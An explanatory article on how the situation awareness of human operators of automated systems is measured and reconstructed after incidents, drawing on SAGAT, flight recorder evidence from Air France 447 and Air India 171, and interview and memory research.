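# Situation awareness of people operating automated systems, and how it is assessed after incidents

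## What situation awareness is and why it cannot be measured after the fact

Situation awareness is what a person perceives and understands about a changing situation, and what they expect to happen next. Research on it began in military aviation and spread to air traffic control, nuclear control rooms, driving and medicine, where people called operators control or supervise systems that keep changing even when no one is watching. When an automated system fails, investigators ask what its operator had seen, understood and expected just before the failure. The same question now arises about people who check the work of AI systems.

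Situation awareness matters to investigators because people act on what they take the situation to be. Barry Strauch of the US National Transportation Safety Board gives an example in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers. In 1994 a warning light came on in the cockpit of a regional airliner on final approach at night. It signalled something fairly harmless. The captain saw the light but took it for a sign of engine failure, broke off the approach and mishandled the engine power. The aircraft crashed about five miles short of the runway.

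### The three levels

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It describes situation awareness as perceiving elements in the surroundings (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2), and projecting their status into the near future (level 3). Projection draws on the first two levels and on the operator's mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. Rival definitions exist and none is universally accepted, as Stanton, Salmon and Walker note in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, but most measurement methods build on Endsley's.

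A car's cruise control can illustrate all three levels. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) recount an incident in which Degani was the driver. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal to override it, driving at about 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control was still on, and nothing in the car indicated it. The ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection. He took his foot off the pedal to let the car slow down. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control resumed, the car surged, and he lost control of it as it entered the intersection, which happened to be empty.

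At level 1, Degani knew about the road, the slope and the falling speed. The only thing he was missing was the state of the cruise control. At level 2, he therefore believed that he alone was controlling the car, and at level 3, he expected it to keep slowing. His plan was sensible given what he believed, and it worked until the car reached 40.

Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean what a person knows at a given moment, and calls the process of acquiring that knowledge "situation assessment". Degani's glance at the speedometer was part of this process, which left him believing that the car would go on slowing. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of seventeen methods by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes a competing model by Smith and Hancock in which awareness arises from a continuous cycle between person and surroundings, so the process is part of awareness. Whichever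 model is right, the distinction is useful for reconstructing an accident. Glances, button presses and spoken questions leave traces of the process, but these don't establish what the person knew, because someone can look straight at an instrument and take nothing in.

### What automation changes

A driver without cruise control gets constant feedback about the car through the pedal. When automation takes over a task, the operator supervises instead and has to know what the machine is doing as well as what is happening on the road or in the sky.

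Much of this concerns modes, the settings of an automated system that determine how it behaves and what its controls do. In another of Andre and Degani's examples, the mute button on a universal remote control does nothing to the television if the remote has been left in video-recorder mode. Andre and Degani define mode awareness as the operator's knowledge of how the system is behaving and will behave in its current mode. They cite research, including Nadine Sarter and David Woods's studies of pilots, that found a lack of mode awareness to be one of the most critical problems in highly automated cockpits.

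Andre and Degani's analysis of the cruise control shows how such a lapse comes about. They map the system's states and the events that move it from one to another. The driver causes every change except one. When a car under manual override slows to the stored speed, the cruise control takes over by itself. The switches look the same whether the system is on with no speed stored or is waiting to resume at 40. A driver who understood the design completely but did not remember setting the speed could not have told from the controls whether the cruise control would take over once they lifted their foot off the accelerator. Andre and Degani deliberately assume that no one should have to rely on memory here. That is a reasonable demand on designers, but it leaves open how much of this lapse was due to the car and how much to a tired driver who had set the speed himself. An airliner's flight computer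 makes many more such changes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude.

Supervising also makes operators less involved in the task. Charles Billings, in the opening commentary of Garland and Endsley's volume, argued that people must be informed of a system's operation and involved in it to stay in command, and observed that pilots of highly automated aircraft feel more distant from the flying. According to Billings, managing the automation can also take more thought than flying by hand, which is why pilots switch it off when they become too busy.

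Operators need a system to be predictable so that they can form a mental model of it, and they come to trust and rely on one that usually works. Billings noted that the same expectations that make a system usable can also lead its operator to blame a new symptom on a familiar cause. Excessive reliance is usually called automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, typically after long trouble-free use. An operator who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be dividing attention sensibly among other duties, and will still miss the rare failure that falls between two checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency by itself. Proving it also requires some standard for how often a careful operator would have checked.

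### Measuring awareness in a simulator

Researchers can measure awareness fairly directly as long as they control the situation. In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), experimenters first use interviews and task analysis to establish what an operator in that job needs to know, then write questions covering all three levels of awareness. They freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask the operator a random selection of the questions. The computer records the actual state of the system and its surroundings at that moment as the ground truth. An expert with access to all the information answers any questions the computer cannot, such as some questions about meaning.

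An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance band around the true value. For an aircraft's groundspeed, Endsley suggests that 10 miles per hour either way might be acceptable. A question the operator leaves unanswered counts as wrong.

Suppose researchers rebuilt Degani's exit ramp in a driving simulator and froze the simulation halfway down the ramp, with the driver's foot already off the pedal. The questions, answers and tolerances below are invented.

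| Question | Level | Driver's answer | Ground truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is the car going? (within 5 mph) | 1 | 55 mph | 52 mph | Correct |
| Does the ramp climb before the intersection? | 1 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Is a speed stored in the cruise control? | 1 | No | Yes, 40 mph | Wrong |
| What will govern the speed if you stay off the pedals? | 2 | Only the slope | The cruise control, from 40 mph | Wrong |
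| How fast will the car enter the intersection if you do? (within 5 mph) | 3 | 25 mph | 40 mph | Wrong |

The driver scores two out of five. The table shows that missing one fact at level 1 led to wrong answers at levels 2 and 3. A single freeze proves little. Endsley has found that 30 to 60 samples of each question are adequate for each design being compared.

It is still not possible to tell from a low score whose failure it was. Richard Pew, also in Garland and Endsley, distinguishes three standards of awareness. Ideal awareness is everything that experts would say the situation required, if they could consider it at leisure or even after the event. Achievable awareness is the part of it that a person with ordinary mental limits could have acquired from well-designed sources of information. Actual awareness is what the operator had. The car in the example does not display the stored speed,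 so a driver who had forgotten setting it would fail the third question however carefully he looked at the dashboard. Pew thought it unfair to judge people against a goal they could not practically reach.

Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted the method for nuclear control rooms. Their version has 105 questions about trends in 35 plant measurements, comparing each measurement with the recent past, its normal level and the next few minutes. They check the answers against time-stamped logs and sort them into four groups: changes the operator reported, changes the operator missed, steady readings correctly called steady, and reports of changes that had not occurred. Plain percentages can mislead because an operator who answers "rising" to every question will catch every rise, and sorting the answers guards against this.

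Freezing a task may alter it. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots who flew 90 simulated combat trials. In a third of the trials they knew that no freeze would come, in a third they expected one that never came, and in the rest they expected one and got it. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down and the number of their own losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions. This is some evidence that freezes do not affect performance, but with six pilots and two coarse measures of success, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Salmon and colleagues still list intrusion among the method's weaknesses, along with its need for a simulator.

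The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed for air traffic controllers, measures awareness without the freeze. The researcher phones a controller who is working and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to answer correctly is the measure of awareness, and the time taken to pick up the phone is the measure of workload. The method suits people who do not memorize every figure but know exactly where to find it. However, asking about two aircraft draws the controller's attention to them, and so may create some of the awareness the question is supposed to measure.

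The easiest method is to let operators rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they score ten aspects of the task from one to seven after finishing it, including the complexity of the situation, the quality of the information and their spare mental capacity. Their answers are not checked against what actually happened, and people can hardly report missing something they never knew about. Halfway down the ramp, Degani would presumably have rated his understanding as high. Salmon and colleagues point out that operators are poor at rating the periods when their awareness was low, which are the periods an investigator would ask about.

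### After an accident

A SAGAT score requires both the operator's answers and the ground truth. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct the ground truth, sometimes in great detail, but they don't have the answers because nobody questioned the operator during the event. Any judgment they then make about the operator's awareness is a post hoc assessment, inferred from other evidence rather than measured at the time.

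Running the test later does not solve the problem either. A surviving operator questioned days afterwards answers from a memory that now includes the accident, whereas Endsley's freezes rely on answers given within minutes. Putting other crews through the same events in a simulator measures only those crews' awareness. Even in the laboratory, Pew noted, SAGAT yields good averages but cannot settle what an operator knew at one particular, perhaps critical, moment, because its freezes and questions are random. This limit matters to accident investigators because they need to know what one person knew at one such moment.

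Behaviour is a weak substitute, as the exit ramp example shows. A recorder in the car that stored speed, pedal positions and the state of the cruise control would show that the driver released the gas at 60 and the car steadily slowed. Down to 41, the recording would be the same whether the driver had forgotten the cruise control or remembered it and meant to brake at 41. Although it would establish the car's state at every instant, investigators could not use it to tell, for nearly all of the slowdown, whether the driver remembered the cruise control.

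The crash of Northwest Airlines flight 255 at Detroit in August 1987, which killed 154 people aboard, shows the same gap in a major accident. Strauch describes how investigators established that the crew had taken off with the wing flaps and slats retracted, which left the wings without enough lift for the climb. The flight data recorder and the wreckage both showed this, and the climb recorded by radar matched how that type of aircraft would perform only with the flaps and slats retracted. The cockpit voice recorder showed that a call from air traffic control had interrupted the pilots' taxi checklist and that they had not checked the flaps afterwards.

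Strauch then infers what the pilots believed. They had selected an airspeed appropriate for extended flaps and slats, and they had discussed the weather before takeoff. Strauch concludes that, almost until impact, they blamed the weather for their trouble climbing. This is probably right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the position of the flaps. A crew that chose the speed while planning the takeoff and then never thought about the flaps again would have left the same airspeed setting as a crew that was sure it had extended them.

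## What data and voice recordings show about what a crew perceived

Flight recorders, like those from Northwest 255, store data on what the aircraft did. To infer what the pilots were aware of, investigators have to work out what the cockpit displayed, then what the crew could have noticed, and then what they did notice.

After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed much of what the pilots had in front of them, in places second by second. Its *Final Report* (2012) usually distinguishes evidence from interpretation.

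### What the recorders hold

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, altitude, control positions and the state of the automatic systems. On flight 447, the data recorder held about 1,300 such measurements. The voice recorder held two hours of cockpit sound, including alarms, the movement of a seat and what may have been a microphone knocking against a panel. Investigators aligned the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second, mainly by matching the stall warnings.

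Alarm logs are more scattered because an aircraft's computers keep fault messages in their own memories. Flight 447 also sent some by radio to the airline during the flight. The messages are meant for maintenance, but they help investigators establish which sensor failed and roughly when. Two of flight 447's computers stored theirs without exact times, so investigators had to work out the timing by comparing them with the other recordings.

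Investigators can also misread a log and conclude that the crew did something they did not. BEA at first concluded from one radioed message that the pilots had changed how their displays presented the flight path. The data recorder later showed that they had not, and BEA found that it had misunderstood what triggers the message.

### From displayed to noticed

Available data are whatever was physically present or on display. To work out what was available, investigators need to know the recorded values, which sensors supplied which screens, and the positions of any switches that change those connections.

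Observable data are the data that the operator could have noticed, given their tasks, attention and knowledge. The voice recorder helps identify them because it captures competing alarms and conversation. Other evidence comes from the layout and lighting of the cockpit, the crew's training, and tests with other pilots. For flight 447, BEA set up a human factors group of pilots, a cognitive scientist, a doctor and its own investigators. The group held that a sign of trouble must be noticeable enough to interrupt what the crew is doing, believable, and quick to identify.

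To claim that a pilot noticed a signal, investigators need a response that is hard to explain otherwise. A remark that names the signal is the best evidence. An action is enough if the pilot had little other reason to take it. Silence is much weaker evidence that the pilot missed the signal, because pilots under pressure do not name everything they see and hear.

### The last minutes of flight 447

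Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. At about 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The less experienced copilot sat on the right and flew the aircraft, with the other on the left as the monitoring pilot.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed readings had become false, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling whatever the pilot does with the stick. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift.

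The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed as it rose. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he kept pulling the nose up. The captain came back at 2:11:42, and within seconds the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

### What the right-hand display showed

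The data recorder stored the speed shown on the left-hand display and on the standby instrument. The flying pilot sat on the right, so the most important speed reading, the one on the right-hand display, was not recorded.

BEA partly reconstructed what the right-hand speed display showed from fault messages in the flight computers. The right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, cleared at least once, and was permanently clear by 2:10:46. BEA worked out two sequences that fitted the evidence, one with the probe frozen for as long as possible and one with it frozen as briefly as possible, but could not tell which was more likely. The speed displayed to the flying pilot is therefore uncertain for most of the climb. Around the end of this period, the monitoring pilot switched the right-hand display to another set of sensors, apparently to give his colleague a good reading.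 That set was still giving false values, so the switch prolonged the problem.

The weather radar picture is also missing from the recordings. Two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot turned up the radar's sensitivity and proposed turning left. BEA inferred from this that the new picture looked different enough to call for a change of plan. This is plausible, but because BEA inferred the picture from the crew's actions, the picture is not independent evidence of why they turned.

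The pilots also had a central screen that displayed up to seven lines of fault messages. BEA reconstructed its contents on the assumption that nobody had cleared a message, since nobody announced doing so. In the reconstruction, no message mentioned unreliable airspeed, and the only speed limit shown was a maximum.

### Noticing the failure

The pilot flying said "I have the controls" almost as soon as the autopilot alarm sounded, and his colleague acknowledged it. This is very strong evidence that they noticed the alarm, because the response was immediate and few other events would explain it. BEA concluded that the loud disconnection alerted the crew to the problem, rather than the speed readings, which had only just begun to change.

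About eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds", and the flying pilot made a similar remark. Both had evidently noticed something wrong with the speed display. But BEA said the monitoring pilot might have meant the reference speeds marked on the scale rather than the airspeed itself. It also could not establish whether the pilots knew how many of the three speed sources had failed.

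Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In Endsley's terms, the remarks are good evidence of perception (level 1) and weak evidence of comprehension (level 2). BEA thought the pilots had not connected the lost readings with the procedure, partly because their simulator session on the subject had produced none of the fault messages that now filled the screen. The monitoring pilot read several of these messages aloud out of order. He also turned on the wing de-icing, so he may have suspected severe icing. BEA suggested that the crew took the messages as signs of additional failures and so thought the problem was much more complicated than a loss of airspeed readings. The voice recording is consistent with this interpretation, but no one on it states this belief.

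### The nose-up inputs

The data recorder captured every movement of the flying pilot's sidestick, the small control stick beside his seat, but the data give no direct evidence of what he was trying to do.

BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand. The alarm had startled him, and false pressure readings made the aircraft appear to have dropped about 300 feet, so he may have wanted to regain altitude. BEA could not explain why he kept pulling. It ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty, because marks on the recovered seat and armrest matched a normal flying position for a man of his build. His control check while taxiing in Rio also showed that he did not accidentally pull back when he moved the stick sideways.

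Several explanations remained:

- Rolling movements, the speed readings or the fault messages took up his attention.
- He was carrying out, more or less consciously, a climb he had already wanted to make.
- He was drawn to clear sky, because the aircraft was flying near the edge of the cloud.
- Making sense of the failure left him too little capacity for flying.
- Turbulence disguised how the aircraft was responding to him.

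The voice recording is some evidence that the pilot was carrying out a planned climb. He had suggested flying higher several times in the preceding half hour, and had considered a non-standard altitude of 36,000 feet. But he never announced a climb after the autopilot disconnected, and he agreed when his colleague told him to descend. BEA concluded that it could not determine what he intended.

Investigators could read the stick movements off a graph, but the monitoring pilot could not easily see them because it was night, the aircraft was in cloud, and one pilot's sidestick is hard to observe from the other seat. He could see their effects on his instruments. After about twenty seconds he remarked, "according to all three you're climbing," and asked his colleague several times to descend.

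BEA wrote that the pilot who was not flying had been unaware of the climb until then. The evidence is that he said nothing about it and was busy reading out fault messages. But the recording would have sounded the same if he had seen the climb begin and expected his colleague to correct it. Once the nose came down a little, he returned to the failure. BEA thought he had probably taken the smaller pitch angle to mean that the flying pilot was dealing with the climb, though he never said so.

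### The stall warning nobody mentioned

The stall warning that began at 2:10:51 lasted 54 seconds and consisted of a synthetic voice repeating "stall", a chirping sound and a light. The aircraft also began to shake, as aircraft do near a stall. Airbus later flew tests in similar conditions to find out how strong the shaking would have been. The test pilots judged it strong enough to deter a pilot from pulling back further at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees. Flight 447 reached that angle six seconds after the warning began. No pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking at any point.

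The evidence about the flying pilot supports three readings, none of them completely.

| Reading | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| He did not hear the warning | An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. In experiments, people under heavy load tend to favour what they see over what they hear. | He selected maximum thrust when the warning began. |
| He heard it and disbelieved it | A brief stall warning had come and gone soon after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots commonly believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only in the normal control mode. | He expressed no doubt about it aloud. |
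| He thought the aircraft was flying too fast | An arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. Some 51 seconds into the warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. | Maximum thrust would make an overspeed worse. |

His increase in thrust is the best evidence that he heard the warning. BEA thought he was probably responding to it. It also suggested that he might have blamed the warning on his own reduction of thrust four seconds earlier and was reversing that reduction. He then asked "I'm in TOGA, right?", referring to the maximum-thrust setting. He may have been unsure where he had put the levers, or he may have been wondering why full thrust had not stopped the warning.

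Many crews who had lost their airspeed indications on earlier flights found the stall warning inconsistent with their situation, which gives some support to the idea that the pilot disbelieved it. The clearest evidence that he feared an overspeed comes almost a minute into the warning. He could have heard the alarm, doubted it and then decided that the shaking and the noise of the air meant excessive speed. BEA concluded that his actions mixed responses to a stall with responses to an overspeed, but it did not settle on one account of how he interpreted the alarm.

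There is less evidence about the monitoring pilot. After the first brief warning he asked "What is that?", which BEA took to mean that he thought the warning irrelevant, although he may not have recognized it. He was trying to call the captain back when the long warning started. BEA argued that a pilot who had recognized an approaching stall would hardly have worried first about keeping the wings level. This is a fair argument that he had not understood the danger, but it does not establish whether he heard the warning.

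BEA was more confident about the captain, with less reason. It wrote that he "certainly" noticed the shaking and heard the warning as he approached the cockpit, but nothing he said or did supports this. BEA's conclusion rests on the shaking and the warning being present, which shows only that he could have noticed them.

The stall warning stopped soon after the captain came in, although the stall had become deeper. When all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning goes silent. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Nothing the crew said shows that they took the renewed alarm as a sign that lowering the nose was wrong, though a pilot could easily have done so. BEA said only that the repeated starts and stops must have made the situation more confusing for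 the captain. The pilots' displays do not show the angle of attack, which would have made the stall plain.

### The flight director

The flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to move the nose and wings to follow a chosen flight path. On flight 447 the bars disappeared and came back several times. The data recorder stored whether they were visible but not where they were, so BEA recalculated their positions from the active modes and the measured speeds. The changes on the two sides happened too close together to have come from button presses, so BEA concluded that neither pilot had switched the bars off.

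When the bars came back at 2:10:26, the system had changed from holding altitude to holding a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The bars stayed visible with that target for nearly a minute, and when the stall warning began, they indicated a slightly higher nose position. Neither pilot called out the change of mode.

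BEA thought it likely that the flying pilot was trying to follow the bars, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude. After the stall warning began, the aircraft's nose stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. This match suggests he was following the bars, but it could have had other causes. When the bars first came back, they indicated a lower nose and he lowered it, but his colleague was also telling him to descend. Later the bars could have led him to a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, which is also the figure pilots memorize for a stall warning just after takeoff. BEA raised the possibility that he had recalled that figure and held to it, so he may have been following the bars, the remembered figure or both.

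At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking the controls and did so. The flying pilot took them back almost immediately, without saying anything. BEA saw this as a breakdown in how the two shared the work, but this was another of the flying pilot's actions that it could not explain.

### The French courts

BEA's task was to prevent further accidents, and it left blame to the courts, which have disagreed. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash. On appeal, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both said they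 would appeal.

The Cour d'appel de Paris rejected the argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident. It faulted Air France for its training and Airbus for, among other things, the design of the message screen. It held that a general message in the first seconds explaining the cause of the failure would have allowed the crew to react properly. BEA's reconstruction supports the premise that no such message appeared, but the recordings cannot show how this crew would have responded to one.

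### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. Public evidence about its pilots is limited. The *Preliminary Report* (2025) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) set out the facts established by then and gave no cause.

The aircraft had two recorders, each storing both data and sound, and one survived well enough to read. It showed that just after 08:08:42 universal time, three seconds after lift-off, the fuel switches for the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Both engines lost power. The first engine's switch returned to "run" at about 08:08:52, and the second followed four seconds later. The engines had begun to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The recording stopped at 08:09:11.

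The recorder also captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replying that he had not. The AAIB paraphrased this exchange without giving the exact words, the time or the speakers. It identified the copilot as the pilot flying and the captain as the pilot monitoring, but those roles do not show who asked the question.

The question implies that one pilot had noticed the cutoff, or its effects, and believed the other was responsible. It is unclear how he knew; he might have seen a hand, the switches or an engine display. The reply is evidence only of what the second pilot said, because he would have said the same thing whether he had not touched the switches, had moved them without realizing it, or was lying. The data establish that the switches changed position and came back, but not who or what moved them.

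The fuel control switches have a locking feature. In 2018 the US aviation regulator warned that some switches on another Boeing model had come with the lock disengaged. It suggested voluntary inspections, which Air India had not made. In July 2026 the Indian government said that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). A sound lock makes it less likely that the switches slipped, but it is not evidence of who might have moved them or why.

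India's government told the Supreme Court in November 2026 that the inquiry was nearly complete, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). At that point, the official record contained no finding that either pilot had cut off the fuel, deliberately or by mistake.

### Cameras in the cockpit

Investigators have long wanted image recordings as well as data and sound. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended crash-protected image recorders for airliners in 2000. BEA did the same in 2011 after reading the recorders from flight 447, and asked that the images cover the whole instrument panel and that strict rules keep them confidential. In July 2025, days after the preliminary report on Air India 171, Willie Walsh, the head of the airline association IATA, said there was a strong argument for cockpit video.

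On flight 447, a camera could have shown investigators the right-hand speed reading, the radar picture, the flight director bars and any message the pilots cleared. On the Air India flight, it might have shown whether someone moved the fuel switches by hand and, if so, who.

Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, object that cockpit cameras would intrude on pilots at work, that recordings would leak or be used in disciplinary and court cases, and that viewers would read too much into them. The worry about leaks is well founded, since in 2011 a French author published a book containing unreleased parts of flight 447's voice recording while the investigation was still under way. The unions also argue that airlines would improve safety more by spending the money for cameras on recording more and better data.

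For flight 447 that last argument is fairly strong. A data recorder could store the right-hand speed and the positions of the flight director bars, and BEA recommended recording both. The argument is weaker for Air India 171, where the recorder stored the position of the fuel switches but not what moved them. More data of the same kind would probably not show that. A camera that films only the instrument panel, as BEA proposed, would intrude less on the pilots, but it could easily miss the fuel switches, which are on the console between the seats.

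## What operators say afterwards, and how far memory can be trusted

When the crew survives, investigators can ask about things that recorders don't capture. On 2 July 1994 a USAir DC-9 flew into a violent downdraught at Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed, killing 37 of the 57 people aboard. Both pilots survived, and in Garland and Endsley's volume Barry Strauch compares their testimony with the recordings. The airport's alarm for wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, had gone off all around the field. The cockpit recording showed that the pilots discussed wind shear, asked how the aircraft ahead had fared and heard that its ride had been smooth. The pilots testified that they had thought the wind-shear alert concerned a part of the airport they would not cross.

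The controller's account supports the pilots, since he told investigators he knew only of an alert at the northeast boundary, and the aircraft was due to cross the northwest boundary. Without his account, investigators would have had trouble telling whether the pilots held their belief during the approach or arrived at it afterwards as an explanation.

### The Critical Decision Method

The Critical Decision Method is a structured interview about what an experienced person noticed and considered during a difficult event. Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s to study fire commanders, whom they could not question during a fire. The interviewer goes through one incident several times, in more detail each time. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes four of these passes, called sweeps.

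The first sweep begins with choosing an incident in which the interviewee made the decisions and affected the outcome. The interviewee tells the story from start to finish, and the interviewer interrupts only if the interviewee goes off topic. The interviewer then asks whether anything relevant happened before or after the events described.

In the second sweep, the interviewer retells the story from notes and invites the operator to correct it. They then build a timeline, sometimes with sticky notes they can reorder, and mark the turning points. One researcher asked emergency commanders which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.

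In the third sweep, the interviewer returns to the turning points with prepared questions about cues and goals. An interviewer asking Degani about the exit ramp might stop at the moment he lifted his foot off the gas pedal and ask what he could see, what he was trying to do and what he expected the car to do next. If he left the cruise control out of all three answers, the omission would be informative, as long as the interviewer had not already mentioned it.

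The fourth sweep consists of what-if questions, such as what a novice would have done or what the person would do differently now. The answers are useful for training, but an investigator has to keep them apart from the other answers because they are opinions formed after the event.

The method can reveal influences that researchers would not have thought to look for. Klein describes a study of US Navy officers in which nearly all of the 14 incidents depended on something that simulations normally leave out, such as doubts about a colleague's competence or the difficulty of waking the commanding officer. He also found that the method works badly for tasks that are repetitive, lack clear feedback or produce no memorable incidents, which excludes much routine monitoring.

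Brown and colleagues accept that people interviewed with Klein's technique may forget, or may invent a stronger rationale for what they did, but reply that the technique was never meant to establish exactly what happened. That is a reasonable defence of research into expertise, but accident investigators do need to know what happened. *Critical Incident Technique*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists similar problems with the older interview technique from which Klein's grew: questionable reliability, dependence on memory, and operators' reluctance to take part when their own performance is under scrutiny.

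### Twenty-four incidents at sea

Ships that have to stay in one place, for instance beside an oil platform, use dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the propellers and thrusters to hold the ship still. Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, used the Critical Decision Method to interview 13 operators with between 4.5 and 33 years' experience of these systems. The operators described 24 incidents that had threatened to become accidents, all of which they had brought under control.

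| What the operators reported | Incidents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identified the initiating event during the incident | 10 |
| Learned of the initiating event only afterwards | 14 |
| Realized beforehand that there was a problem | 19 |
| Expected the incident | 5 |
| Recovered by following set procedures | 18 |

In nine incidents the operator realized that something was wrong without knowing what had caused it. Øvergård and colleagues take this as a sign that comprehension (level 2) can occur without perception (level 1). They also offer a simpler explanation, which seems more likely: the operators had noticed the ship leaving its position, or a reading that did not fit. In that case they had perceived an effect of the problem but not its cause.

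An operator could follow the procedure and save the ship without knowing the cause. If one of those incidents had ended in a collision, investigators might well have listed not knowing the cause as a failure of awareness.

All of these counts rest on memory. The operators chose which incidents to describe, the paper gives no dates for them, and the researchers did not check the accounts against ships' logs. The interviews were most useful for separating what operators knew at the time from what they found out later, but memory tends to blur that distinction.

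### What happens to a memory

In SAGAT, researchers freeze a simulation and ask some questions within seconds and others minutes later, so they can compare early answers with late ones. In her 1995 tests, Endsley found no problem with memory decay for up to five or six minutes. A witness interviewed days after an accident, however, has usually learned the outcome and talked to other people about it.

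Later information can change what people remember seeing. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and another 50 how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. The other 50 weren't asked about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, which the film didn't show. Sixteen of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the third.

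People's memory of how sure they were is also easy to change. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield had 352 people watch a security video and pick out the gunman from photographs that did not include him. Those who were then told they had chosen correctly remembered being more certain when they chose, and having had a better view of the gunman, than those who received no feedback. An operator who knows how an incident ended has received similar feedback.

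Operators' accounts of their reasons are even less reliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what would cause it, because they cannot observe the actual cause.

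The experiment is a somewhat unfair comparison for operators, because shoppers choosing between identical stockings had no good reason to give, whereas an operator following a checklist does. It shows that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but not that they usually are. Klein defends self-reports on similar grounds and cites studies in which they were more valid than measures of behaviour. Even so, he advises interviewers to ask which cues and patterns someone noticed rather than why they made a decision.

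Other users of Klein's method are less cautious than he is. Burke and Hendry, in *Decision making on the London incident ground*, present it as a way to find out why things happened as well as what happened. Brown and colleagues include sample questions about the main reasons for a decision and how certain the person felt about it. Klein's advice looks safer for accident work. Investigators can give most weight to what operators say they saw, heard and did, particularly if they say it before learning what the recordings contain. What operators say about times, reasons and how confident they were needs support from other evidence.

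### Helping people remember

Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview so that police could help witnesses recall more without leading them. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings and recall their state of mind at the time, to report everything, however trivial, to go through the events in a different order, and to describe them from another person's position.

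In a trial published in 1985, Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues showed 89 students films of violent crimes and had experienced law-enforcement officers question them two days later. The cognitive interview produced an average of about 41 correct details and seven errors, compared with 29 correct details and six errors from the officers' usual interview. Günter Köhnken and colleagues combined 42 studies in 1999 and found that the cognitive interview produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. About 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were accurate, compared with 82% from standard ones.

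The technique therefore produces more information of about the same quality. However, most of these trials tested people who had watched an event, whereas an operator was busy controlling one. The change of position also seems risky in accident investigations, because a pilot asked what his colleague could see may guess.

Replaying footage of the event is a stronger prompt for memory. Cohen Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted head-mounted cameras to fire commanders at 33 incidents in the UK, coded the footage independently and used it to prompt the commanders' recollections. Such footage settles the order and timing of events. But it also shows things the commander did not notice at the time, and a commander who watches the replay may later remember noticing them.

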